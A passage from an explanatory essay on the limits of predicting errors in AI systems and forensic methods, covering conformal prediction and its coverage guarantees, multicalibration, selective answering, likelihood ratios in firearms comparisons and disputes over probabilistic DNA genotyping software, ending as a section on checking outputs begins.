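All four methods work less well on new kinds of items. ADeLe became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones on new benchmarks, the forecasting model's confidence was nearly useless on one news source, and people generalised badly from the answers they had seen. The reference-class problem explains why. A predictor learns which features went with errors in the past, and an overseer who uses it assumes those features predict errors in the same way for the current item.

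Rare errors are hard to predict because they leave few examples to learn from. A model that is right 99.5% of the time makes about five mistakes on 1,000 test items, far too few to show which of 19 features matter. Kellman and colleagues had the same difficulty with false positives, which made up 3% of the answers on different-source pairs.

Even a good predictor gives mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 20% of 10,000 answers are wrong, it flags 1,600 wrong answers and 800 right ones, so two-thirds of its warnings are correct. If 0.5% are wrong, it flags 40 wrong answers and 995 right ones, and only 4% of its warnings are correct. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. The warnings are still useful if checking takes little effort, since rechecking about a tenth of the answers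 would remove four-fifths of the mistakes. But reviewers who find nothing wrong in 24 cases out of 25 may stop looking carefully.

There are some errors that none of these methods can detect. For example, two wordings of a question can get the same ADeLe scores but different answers from the model. Such errors can be unpredictable either because they are random or because nobody has found the pattern. System B fails at random on 5% of runs whatever the item, so no feature of the item could ever raise the AUROC above 0.5. System C always fails on the same 5% of items. Its AUROC is also 0.5 today, but it would rise to 1 if someone found what those items have in common, and system C's errors would then be as predictable as system A's.

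Zhou and colleagues similarly distinguish uncertainty that better features could reduce from irreducible uncertainty, but they wrongly count memorised test items and sensitivity to wording as sources of the irreducible kind. A developer with access to the training data could check whether a test item was in it, so whether an error is predictable depends partly on who is trying to predict it. And if a certain wording always makes a model fail, the wording is a feature that the rubrics don't cover.

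Noise also limits what a predictor can achieve on a mixed system. In the earlier example, where e(x) is 0.01 on half the items and 0.09 on the other half, even someone who knew every item's e(x) exactly could only reach an AUROC of 0.71. That would be poor for a system like C, where 1 is possible, so we can't judge a predictor by its AUROC without knowing the highest achievable value.

A tester can estimate that limit by running each item twenty times and using the success rate in the first ten runs to predict the results of the other ten. If a predictor based on features does about as well, most of the remaining errors are noise, so better features won't help, and the overseer should rerun the system or have somebody check its answers. If the predictor does much worse, it is worth looking for something else about the items that is causing the errors.

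## What can and cannot be guaranteed for a single item

Confidence scores and difficulty predictors can be wrong about the item at hand, and nothing described so far limits how often. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, provides a limit by turning any confidence score, good or bad, into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a rate the overseer chooses. But that rate is an average over items, and statisticians have proved that no method can usefully guarantee it for each item without assumptions about how errors arise.

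### Turning old scores into a set of answers

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure for a model that gives each possible answer a probability:

1. Collect n items with known answers that the model did not see in training. These form the *calibration set*.
2. Give each item a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave the right answer.
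3. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Sort the scores and take the kth smallest as the cut-off, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new item, work out the score that each possible answer would have if it were right, and return every answer that scores no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose a tester has nine multiple-choice questions and wants the set to contain the right answer 80% of the time. The nine scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.10, 0.18, 0.33, 0.52, 0.75 and 0.93. Since k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, the cut-off is the eighth score, 0.75, and the tester returns every option with a probability of at least 25%. For a new question with four options, the set contains one answer if the model gives them probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%, and two if it gives them 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%.

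The proof requires the new item to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that the ten items were equally likely to turn up in any order. The score of the new item's right answer is then equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores. It is among the eight smallest with probability 8/10, and then it is no higher than the eighth smallest of the other nine, so the right answer is in the set. This argument doesn't require the model to be accurate. In general, with n old items and no tied scores, the set contains the right answer with probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

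Statisticians call the probability that the set contains the truth *coverage*. In the discussion of abstention, the word meant the share of questions a model answers, but from here on it means only this probability.

The 80% is also an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn. With nine items, one calibration set in twenty would give a cut-off that covers less than about 57% of new items. With 500 items and a target of 90%, one in twenty would give a cut-off that covers less than about 88%. Because k can't exceed n, a 95% target needs at least 19 calibration items and a 99% target at least 99.

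A bad score doesn't break the guarantee, but it makes the sets too large to be useful. System C's single answer is right on 95% of items, which is enough for a 95% target, but it has no score that picks out the wrong answers. To reach 99%, the tester would have to add more answers on about four-fifths of items, even though the first answer was already right on nearly all of them.

### Withholding claims

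Nobody can list every possible answer to an open question. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) therefore adapted the method to remove doubtful claims from a written answer. Software splits the answer into claims, scores each one and deletes those below a cut-off. For each calibration answer, the tester finds the lowest cut-off that would leave only true claims. The tester then uses the kth smallest of these values, as before, as the cut-off for new answers. On average, at least 1 − α of filtered answers will contain no false claim.

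An answer with every claim deleted contains no false claim, so it counts as a success, much as inconclusive answers counted as correct in the firearms studies. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested two models from 2024 on three sets of 60 questions whose answers the models had to assemble from several rounds of document searches. Without filtering, between 56% and 76% of responses contained only supported claims. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to between 95.8% and 97.2%, but it kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left only 10% to 51% of responses with any claims at all.

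The promise also applies to all responses, including empty ones, so a user who reads only the non-empty ones can face an error rate several times the nominal 5%. In every setting, at least 2.8% of all responses still contained an unsupported claim, and an empty response cannot contain one. In the setting where only 9.7% of responses had anything left, at least 29% of those therefore contained an unsupported claim. The 29% is rough because that setting had only about six non-empty responses and a language model judged which claims were supported.

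Some of the claims are lost because the calibration sets are small. With 30 calibration answers and a 95% target, k is 30, so the cut-off is the highest of the 30 values. A single false claim with a high score then determines how much the software deletes from all the other answers.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, also found many empty answers at high targets, with different models and larger sets of questions. They point out that filtering can only remove claims, so it can't repair an answer that lacked the necessary facts. Better scores would reduce the losses, and they don't have to come from large models. Small models trained to check whether a text supports a claim did as well as large language models or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

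### Why no method can promise this for every item

Coverage of 90% overall is compatible with 97.5% on the easy four-fifths of items and 60% on the hard fifth, because 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%. The overall figure is *marginal coverage*. An overseer with one item would prefer *conditional coverage*, which means at least 90% for items exactly like this one. If C(x) is the set that the method returns for item x, and Y is the right answer, the two requirements are

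marginal: P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

conditional: P(Y is in C(X), given X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The doctor's 95% ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25.

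Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, had already proved that no useful method can guarantee exact conditional coverage when the answer is a number. A method that achieves it for every possible distribution of the data must give ranges of infinite average length for almost every item, except those with a positive chance of appearing again.

Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee, which requires coverage of 1 − α in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population, however anyone defines the subgroup. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for overall coverage of 1 − αδ. For 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population, the overall target would be 99.5%. Even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would make up at most 5% of it. However, the ranges would be much wider than ordinary 95% ranges.

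Their theorem shows that no method does essentially better. Let L(q) be the shortest average length that gives overall coverage q to someone who knows the true distribution. If no single item has a positive probability of its own, any method that meets the subgroup requirement for all distributions has an average length of at least

the minimum, over c from 0 to 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ).

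Setting c to 1 gives the crude method. Smaller values give variants with an even higher target for overall coverage, but these return an empty set on some items at random.

The theorem holds because a finite sample can't rule out a hidden subgroup. Suppose we draw a list of a billion patients from the population and mark the tenth with the most extreme results. If the people on this list were the whole population, the marked patients would be a subgroup of 10%, so the method would have to cover 95% of them. But a study of a thousand patients from the list would almost never include the same person twice, so its data would look the same as data from the original population. The method must therefore also cover 95% of the most extreme tenth of results in the original population, which only very wide ranges can do.

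*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a related result about e(x) for outcomes that are either right or wrong. Suppose a method must produce, for any system, an interval that contains e(x) for 95% of new items. If the system is B, with e(x) = 0.05 on every item, the interval's average length must be at least 0.5, even after a billion test items. This is because, when every test item is different and the tester runs each one once, B produces the same data as C, and as a system that fails half the time on an unrecognisable tenth of items. All three show 5% errors with no pattern, so the interval has to allow for each of them. The bound doesn't apply if the tester runs each test item many times, which would distinguish B from C, though C's bad items would still be unrecognisable.

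One way around these results is to make assumptions. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) contrasts conformal prediction with ordinary linear regression. If outcomes follow a straight line plus bell-shaped noise of constant size, the textbook prediction interval for regression has the right coverage at every x. Nobody has an equally trustworthy formula for a language model's errors. The other way is to deal only with items that recur, because the theorems don't apply to them. For example, a pharmacy that allows only 200 fixed questions can test each one separately.

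### Groups named in advance

A tester can get guarantees for groups named beforehand. The simplest method is to calibrate each group separately, which multiplies the number of items with known answers needed by the number of groups. If groups overlap, Barber and colleagues calculate a cut-off for every sufficiently large group that contains the new item and use the most cautious one. This gives useful results as long as the groups are simple relative to the amount of data. If the groups are so varied that they can pick out any subset of 2n + 2 items, the impossibility result applies again.

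*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) describes a method that gives exact coverage for every group in any finite list, even if the groups overlap. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024), Cherian, Gibbs and Candès extended the method to claims by language models and tuned the scores so that filtering removes fewer true claims.

These methods would only partly help the pharmacist who asked in Portuguese about a child's dose. A tester could guarantee 90% coverage for questions about drugs, for questions about children and for questions in Portuguese. But coverage could still be zero for questions that belong to all three groups, if they make up less than a tenth of each. To guarantee coverage for them, the tester would have to define the combination as its own group and find enough examples of it.

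*Multicalibration*, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies the same idea to confidence scores. When a model states 90% confidence, its answers might be right 90% of the time overall, but 98% of the time in English and 58% in Portuguese. A multicalibrated score is accurate in every group on the list at once. As *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) explains, correcting the score separately in each group fails when groups overlap or are too numerous to list. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the multicalibration error is

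the maximum over groups of Σ over confidence levels v of |E[(v − Y) × 1(item is in the group and has confidence v)]|,

where E is the average over all items and 1(…) is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), reducing multicalibration error to ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ items when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data instead of four. For a small, fixed set of groups the rate is still 1/ε², but ten overlapping groups can divide the items into as many as 1,024 combinations of group membership, each of which needs data.

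This definition gives small groups little protection because it averages over all items, not just those in the group. If Portuguese questions make up 1% of the total, the model could state 99% confidence on all of them, get every one wrong and add less than 0.01 to the error. A tester who cares about a small group has to set ε well below that group's share.

### Limiting errors among the answers a system gives

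A user who sees only the answers a system chose to give needs a limit on the error rate among those. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, provide one for language models that judge which of two responses is better. The tester picks the loosest confidence threshold at which

number of wrong answers given − α × number of answers given ≤ −1.

With α at 10%, ten right answers and no wrong ones are just enough, while five wrong answers are allowed only if there are at least 60 answers in total. The −1 leaves room for the next answer to be wrong. At a 10% target, between 9.7% and 9.9% of accepted judgements were wrong. *LEC* (2025) uses the same kind of limit and had 4.97% errors at a 5% target on a set of common-sense questions.

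These limits hold on average over possible calibration sets, so an overseer who wants 95% confidence that this particular system's error rate is below the target needs more data. The table gives the fewest answered test items that would be enough if every answer were right. For the last two columns, the tester must fix the threshold before looking at these items.

| Highest acceptable error rate | On average | With 95% confidence | With 95% confidence in five separate groups at once |
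|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 29 | 220 |
| 5% | 20 | 59 | 450 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 2,295 |

The last column allows each group a 1% chance of a misleading result, so that the chances for the five groups add up to 5%. Any wrong answer or abstention raises the number of questions needed. If the system answers only a fifth of the questions, the tester needs about 295 questions to get 59 answers.

Guarantees about average error are also harder to prove than ordinary coverage guarantees. Loosening the threshold can raise or lower the error rate, since the newly admitted answers may be right, and *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) warns that the standard theorem therefore doesn't apply directly. Checking the chosen threshold on fresh items avoids relying on that theorem.

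The share of answers a system has to withhold to meet an error target can vary greatly from one set of questions to another. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that a Qwen model got 43.9% of English questions wrong, but only 9.8% of the fifth it was most confident about. In Arabic, the same selection reduced the error rate only from 57.0% to 35.4%. An overseer who accepts 10% errors could therefore use about a fifth of the English answers, but even the most confident fifth of the Arabic answers would contain too many errors. The two tests used different questions, so language may not be the cause.

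A system can send doubtful cases to a slower or better-informed check instead of abstaining. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applied this to a language-model judge, which gave more verdicts than with abstention alone while its error rate stayed within the target.

### When new items differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that new items resemble the calibration items. Like an average error rate, overall coverage gets worse when hard items become more common. If hard items in the earlier example grow from a fifth of the total to half, coverage falls from 90% to 79%. When only the mix of known groups changes, *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) restores the guarantee by weighting each group's calibration scores according to the group's new share. This doesn't work for kinds of items that were missing from the calibration set.

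*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) measured how a changed mix of questions affected small language models that could abstain. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded its 10% limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for groups and subgroups eliminated the violations on a set of school science questions for the two more accurate models, but the share of questions these models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder exam, some models abstained on every question.

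A guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only two settings of eight small models: the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, and the numerical precision of its calculations. In one comparison with a 90% target, coverage was 90.2% when calibration and use had the same settings. When the settings differed, it averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8%. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the model's top answer, so a correct answer ranked second can miss a cut-off set at a higher temperature. A tester can calibrate under every setting that might occur and use the most cautious cut-off, but this makes the answer sets larger.

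For written answers, Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on claims by GPT-4 and applied it to claims by other models. The share of fully correct answers fell below the target, with the largest drop in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding a similar share of false claims to the calibration set returned the share of fully correct answers to the target, but the filter then left far more answers empty.

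### Choosing the classes

Every attainable guarantee covers a group of items, so an overseer has to ask who chose the groups and why. In the experiment by Salem and colleagues, the groups included difficulty levels. Without those levels, violations on the science questions returned to 11%, the same as with a single threshold. The mathematics is valid for either list of groups, so an overseer can't use it to decide which list is right.

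A developer has reason to prefer broad classes, which need less data and usually let the system answer more questions. The overseer should ask for narrower ones wherever earlier tests found different error rates or a mistake would do serious harm. The classes must depend on features visible before anyone knows the answer, and the tester should fix them before seeing the results, because anyone who searches enough groupings will always find some that look safe. For each class, the developer should publish the number of calibration items and the share of answers withheld. If the pharmacist's question belongs to a class with only twelve calibration items, the developer can't offer a 95% guarantee for that class, and the pharmacist has to rely on a broader class or check the dose another way.

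## Reporting strength of evidence, and the case of DNA software

Even a guaranteed error rate describes a whole class of items. The overseer usually knows other things about the particular item and needs a way to combine them with the system's output. Some researchers and professional bodies in forensic science therefore want examiners to report how strongly their findings support one explanation over another, instead of giving verdicts. Biedermann would abolish "identification", "exclusion" and "inconclusive", and points out that nobody would be arguing over how to score inconclusive answers if courts had never accepted such verdicts.

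### How a likelihood ratio works

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a finding is under one hypothesis than under its rival. For two bullets it is

LR = P(finding, if the same gun fired both) / P(finding, if different guns did).

A ratio above 1 favours the same gun, a ratio below 1 favours different guns, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. A juror who already has a view of the odds can update it by multiplying:

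odds after the finding = LR × odds before it.

The odds after a comparison depend heavily on the odds before it. Aggadi, Zeller and Busey (2024), in *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, imagine a finding with a likelihood ratio of 10,000. If 100,000 guns could equally well have fired the bullet, the odds that a particular gun did are about 1 to 100,000 before the comparison and 1 to 10 after it, so that gun is still probably the wrong one. If only four guns could have fired it, the odds go from 1 to 3 to about 3,300 to 1.

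An examiner who declares an identification is in effect stating the odds after the finding, usually without knowing how many guns could have been used or what the other evidence is. The examiner can instead report a ratio, which states only how much the comparison changes the odds and leaves the other factors to the court.

Confidence scores from AI models have the same weakness as verdicts. Suppose half the programs in a test contain a bug, and when a model is 90% confident of having found one, it is right 90% of the time. Those answers turn odds of 1 to 1 into 9 to 1, so their likelihood ratio is 9. If only 1% of programs in actual use contain a bug, the odds after such an answer are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, and the chance of a bug is about 8% rather than 90%. The ratio still holds as long as the buggy and clean programs each resemble their counterparts in the test.

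A likelihood ratio for each conclusion can be calculated from a two-by-three table of results. In Houston's mock cases, examiners answered "inconclusive" for 31% of same-source pairs and 74% of different-source pairs, which gives a ratio of 0.31/0.74 = 0.42. An inconclusive answer is therefore mild evidence for different guns, and would lower a 50% chance that the same gun fired both items to 30%.

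The ratio for an identification is 0.69/0, because Houston's examiners made no false identifications. An infinite ratio would mean that no other evidence could outweigh the examiner's conclusion, which is absurd. The examiners made only 143 different-source comparisons, so the actual false positive rate could still be about 2%, which would make the ratio only about 33. To show that the ratio was at least 10,000, the laboratory would need about 43,000 independent different-source comparisons without an error.

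### The examiner's word and the marks themselves

Biedermann objects that ratios of this kind measure the value of the examiner's conclusion, not of the marks in the case. An identification might rest on a clear fingermark with twenty or more *minutiae* (points where a ridge ends or splits) or on a smeared one with fewer than ten. Both get the same ratio, because the study counted only conclusions of "identification". Biedermann calls this "examiner diagnosticism" and wants the ratio to depend on how distinctive the observed features are.

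The objection is correct about what the averaging loses, but a court also needs to know how far to trust the person who read the marks. Suppose the features are rare enough to justify a ratio of a million, but the laboratory misreads or mixes up samples and reports a false match in one of every 1,000 cases where the sources are different. The ratio for its report can't exceed 1,000, however distinctive the marks are. Aggadi and colleagues make a similar distinction. Another team calculated ratios of 10,000 to 10 billion from statistical comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases, and Aggadi and colleagues explain that their own ratios are so much lower because they were measuring the value of human testimony about the marks.

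Their method gives each pair in the FBI/Ames study its own ratio, which goes some way towards meeting Biedermann's objection:

1. Assume that each examiner finishes a comparison with an impression somewhere on a scale of support for the same gun. Four thresholds divide the scale into the five possible conclusions.
2. For each pair, fit a bell curve to the answers that all its examiners gave. The centre of the curve is the typical impression, and its width shows how much the examiners differed.
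3. Add up the curves for all same-source pairs, do the same for all different-source pairs, and rescale each total to an area of 1.
4. At the centre of the pair's own curve, divide the height of the same-source total by the height of the different-source total.

Among the bullet pairs that most examiners identified, the ratios ranged from about 5 to over 100,000. For the pair with the lowest ratio, 30 of 52 examiners had declared an identification, and for the pair with the highest, all 26 had. For cartridge cases, the ratios ranged from 8 to about 800. On one widely used verbal scale, a ratio below 10 counts as weak support and one above 10,000 as very strong. Earlier research by Busey and a colleague found that examiners and laypeople both take "identification" to mean a ratio above 100,000, so an examiner who uses the word can overstate the evidence ten-thousandfold.

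The low ratios apply to one examiner's typical impression. Pooling everyone's answers gave every same-source pair a ratio above 1 and every different-source pair a ratio below 1. Several examiners working independently should therefore provide much stronger evidence than any one of them, even on a difficult pair. A real case rarely has more than two examiners, so Aggadi and colleagues suggest showing the examiner about six benchmark pairs with known ratios. The examiner would place the new pair among them, and software would convert its position into a ratio.

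In *Commentary on*, a letter about this method, Morrison (2025) welcomed the use of likelihood ratios but argued that the ones this method produces would mean little in a particular case. The data came from many examiners, and the examiner in the case may be much better or worse than average. The test pairs may also have been easier or harder than the evidence, and the examiners knew they were in a study. No one had yet tried out the benchmark display.

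Morrison proposes starting with other examiners' results and updating them with blind tests of the examiner in question. Suppose the others' results are given the weight of 100 same-source and 100 different-source pairs, with 75 correct identifications and one false one. The ratio of the two rates is 75. The examiner then correctly identifies 45 of 50 same-source pairs and makes no false identifications on 50 different-source pairs. The combined rates are 120/150 and 1/150, so the ratio rises to 120. As blind tests accumulate, the examiner's own record counts for more. Morrison would also add terms for how difficult the conditions are and for examiners who struggle with particular conditions. That requires many more tests, and somebody still has to decide which conditions apply to the case.

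### How software interprets mixed DNA

Programs that interpret mixed DNA calculate their ratios from the trace itself, as Biedermann wants. A swab from a gun or a door handle often carries DNA from several people. A laboratory tests about twenty places in the DNA, and at each one a person has two variants, called *alleles*, one from each parent. The instrument shows alleles as peaks, and a higher peak generally means more DNA. Nobody can see directly which peaks belong to which person. Some people share alleles, and someone who left only a few cells may have peaks missing.

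*Probabilistic genotyping* programs, such as STRmix and TrueAllele, weigh the possibilities in roughly three steps:

1. The analyst enters the peaks, the frequency of each allele in the relevant population and, in most programs, the number of people who contributed.
2. The program works through possible combinations of the contributors' alleles and calculates how well each would explain the peaks.
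3. It works out how probable the peaks are if the suspect is one of the contributors and how probable they are if an unknown person contributed instead, and divides the first probability by the second.

How far to trust the result depends on the sample. *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a NIST review (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), lists what makes a sample hard. It may contain DNA from many people, very little from one of them, or nearly equal amounts from several, so that peak heights don't help to tell them apart. The DNA may also have degraded, or some of the contributors may be relatives, who share many alleles. A good program's likelihood ratio moves towards 1 as the sample gets poorer, so a reader can see from the ratio that the evidence is weak, which an examiner's "identification" doesn't show.

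Laboratories validate a program by mixing DNA from known people and calculating ratios for both contributors and non-contributors. Adamowicz, Rambo and Clarke ran more than 2,600 analyses on over 280 mixtures of DNA from two to five people (*Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software*, 2022). *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* (2026), a survey of methods, describes a validation of STRmix in which 31 laboratories contributed 2,825 mixtures. These tests show how often a ratio falls on the wrong side of 1, but they can't show whether a ratio of a million should have been a thousand.

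### Testing a ratio that has no right answer

No answer key could settle that, because, as Butler and colleagues stress, no sample has a single true likelihood ratio. The suspect either contributed to the sample or didn't, and someone who knew which would not need a ratio. For someone who doesn't know, a ratio measures how strongly the peaks support one hypothesis over another, and it depends on the model of how peaks arise, the allele frequencies and the pair of hypotheses used. Two competent analysts can choose these differently and both calculate correctly.

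What a tester can check is calibration, much as with a model's confidence scores. If a program's ratios are well calibrated, a ratio of v turns up v times as often among contributors as among non-contributors. It follows that

P(ratio of x or more, for a non-contributor) ≤ 1/x.

If a tester runs 100,000 non-contributors through a program, at most about 100 of them should get a ratio of 1,000 or more. If 500 do, the program's ratios are too high. Testers can generate non-contributors' profiles by computer, so large tests are much easier to run than with bullets. But checking a ratio of a billion takes over a billion profiles, unless the tester generates profiles that resemble the mixture and then corrects for how rare they are.

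As with confidence scores, good calibration isn't enough. A program that gave everyone a likelihood ratio of 1 would be well calibrated but couldn't distinguish one person from another, and a good average can hide poor calibration on difficult samples. Butler and colleagues consider it inappropriate to apply an overall reliability statement to a specific case, and ask for results from known samples of similar complexity.

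### Two programs, one sample

Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, examined a federal drug case in which two programs analysed the same DNA from a package. Both favoured the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed to the DNA. But STRmix gave a ratio of 24 for that hypothesis, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

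The gap could easily matter. If other evidence had made it 100 to 1 that the defendant's DNA was on the package, STRmix's result would have reduced those odds to about 4 to 1, and TrueAllele's lowest figure would have reduced them to 1 to 12,000. Thompson went through the calculation one DNA location at a time and traced the gap to differences in the programs' models, the peaks they counted and their estimates of how much DNA each person had left. TrueAllele also assigned ratios at some locations by what Thompson called an ad hoc procedure. Thompson concluded that such results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions".

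*Commentary on* (Perlin, Butt and Wilson, 2024), a reply led by a scientist at TrueAllele's maker, attributes the difference to the data each program used. Laboratories usually ignore peaks below a certain height because they may be noise. TrueAllele models the noise instead, so it used 210 peaks where STRmix used 24. Perlin and colleagues reran STRmix with different cut-offs, measured in units of fluorescence.

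| Lowest peak counted | Number of peaks | STRmix ratio in favour of non-contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 90 units | 11 | 3.35 |
| 40 units (as reported in the case) | 24 | 24 |
| 20 units | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 units | 54 | 4.8 million |

They concluded that more data gives more information. The last two rows don't quite fit that conclusion, because adding 16 peaks made the evidence about six times weaker. A larger ratio also isn't necessarily better, since some of the extra peaks may be noise and nobody knows for certain whose DNA was on the package.

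Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2024), in *Commentary On*, also found that the two programs' results became more similar when their inputs did. One of the team works at the institute that makes STRmix. The team opposed Thompson's suggestion that analysts vary the cut-off in casework. They called it pointless and potentially dangerous because it would leave an analyst with several ratios and no proper way to choose between them. They argued that the cut-off should depend on whether the extra peaks are reliable data. Thompson also wanted separate ratios for two and three contributors, whereas Kalafut and colleagues would combine the possibilities into one ratio.

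Everyone in this exchange has some interest in it. TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, reports on its page *TrueAllele solves uninterpretable DNA in mother and daughter double homicide* (2023) that the prosecutor had retained Thompson as an expert. The replies explain the gap between the two results, but a court that received only one of them would still not have known how much it depended on the cut-off. Kalafut and colleagues are right that nobody should choose a cut-off by looking at the ratio it produces. A laboratory can avoid that by testing several cut-offs on known samples beforehand and adopting the one that gives the best-calibrated ratios. It can then tell the court how much the ratio in the case would change under the others.

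Known samples could hardly confirm TrueAllele's figure directly. Testing the calibration of an exclusion requires true contributors, and a well-calibrated program would give such a strong exclusion to fewer than one in 1.2 million of them. Every contributor tested has to be in a real mixture, and the largest public collection that the NIST review describes has 5,160 mixtures with about 18,000 contributions. A figure in the millions therefore depends on the model being right far beyond what anyone has observed.

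Larger comparisons also show big differences. Butler and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Susan Greenspoon and colleagues, who ran both programs on 48 mock mixtures and compared 152 ratios. The two programs' ratios were within a factor of 100 of each other in 52% of comparisons and differed by at least a factor of 10,000 in 26%. Only 9% differed in a way that would probably have changed the conclusion. In the worst case, which involved four people and degraded DNA, one program's ratio favoured contribution by more than a million to one and the other's favoured non-contribution by more than ten million to one. But when three laboratories ran STRmix on identical input files, over 92% of the ratios agreed to within a factor of ten. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the choice of model and inputs.

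### What the NIST review concluded

Butler and colleagues used public data to assess how reliable mixture interpretation is. They collected 72 published articles on the software, 20 laboratories' summaries of their own validations, 20 studies comparing laboratories, and more than ten years of proficiency tests. They concluded that the public validation data lacked the detail an outsider would need to judge reliability. Many sources left out the individual ratios or how many alleles the contributors shared. The proficiency tests mostly used one person's DNA or simple mixtures of two people with plenty of DNA, so good results on them were weak evidence of reliability in difficult cases.

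A harder proficiency test, using a four-person mixture with some alleles missing, gave much less reassuring results. Participants put the number of contributors at three to five, reported likelihood ratios from 10² to 10²⁸, and made seven false exclusions.

Several laboratories offered to show the NIST team their validation data privately. The team declined because the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratories and still couldn't check the data. In the final report, the team also dropped its original aim of assessing overall reliability, explaining that even complete data would not have made this possible without a true ratio to compare with.

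The review called probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for mixtures, as long as a laboratory has tested it on known samples as complex as those in its cases. Many laboratories may have done this testing, but outsiders can't confirm it. The review did not find the software unreliable.

### The range of validation

The legal scholar Edward Imwinkelried, whose 2020 article Biedermann cites, calls this condition the *range of validation*. A program is validated only for samples like those in its tests. A document from New York City, for example, describes the validation of STRmix version 2.7 with one brand of DNA kit on one model of instrument. Some laboratories also set limits on the samples they will interpret, such as at most four contributors or at least 100 picograms of DNA.

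The limits have to apply to combinations of conditions. Tests on four-person mixtures with plenty of DNA and on two-person mixtures with very little don't show how a program performs on four-person mixtures with very little. If a laboratory distinguished four numbers of contributors, five amounts of DNA, four sets of proportions, three levels of degradation and three degrees of relatedness, it would have 720 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate in each is below 5% would take 59 error-free tests per combination, or more than 42,000 altogether.

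Laboratories can manage with far fewer tests because they know which samples are harder. Butler and colleagues note that good results on samples more complex than the one in the case can justify confidence in the simpler one, even if the laboratory has tested few samples exactly like it. A laboratory can therefore concentrate its tests on samples near the difficult end of its range.

### An operating range for a general-purpose model

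A developer could state a similar range for one use of a language model. The range might cover one model version with one prompt, used to list the current drugs in typed English discharge letters of up to four pages for adult patients. Software can check most of these conditions before the model runs and send any letter that fails a check to a person. A tester can then measure the error rate on letters within the range, with extra tests near its limits.

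Stating a range for everything a general-purpose model does is much harder. Biology and chemistry explain why having little DNA or many contributors makes DNA samples harder to interpret, but nobody has a comparable theory of which features of a question affect a language model's accuracy. The nonsense text in Zhang's experiment affected different questions in different models. Demand scales such as ADeLe's are an attempt to list these features, but their predictions were less accurate on new benchmarks. Twenty features at three levels each would give about 3.5 billion combinations to test.

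A tester also can't safely assume that a model that does well on the hardest items will do well on the rest. Models sometimes fail on items that people find easy, so a good score on graduate-level chemistry doesn't establish that a model will copy a dose correctly from a table. Testing the hardest items is the shortcut that makes DNA validation practical, but it is much less dependable for AI models.

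Even a well-drawn boundary is useful only if the overseer can tell which side of it an item is on. DNA analysts have this difficulty too. Some participants counted three or five contributors in a four-person mixture. A language model's range might exclude questions that rest on a false assumption, but a user who recognised the false assumption would seldom ask the question. The check for whether an item is in range therefore has its own error rate, which a tester can measure by mixing known out-of-range items into ordinary work and counting how many the check misses.

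## Checking outputs directly

An overseer who can't tell which items are risky can still examine each output. This doesn't require a theory of why the system fails, so it can catch errors like system C's, which no confidence score identifies. But some checks take much more effort than others, and some tend to repeat the mistakes they are meant to catch.

### Proofs and tests

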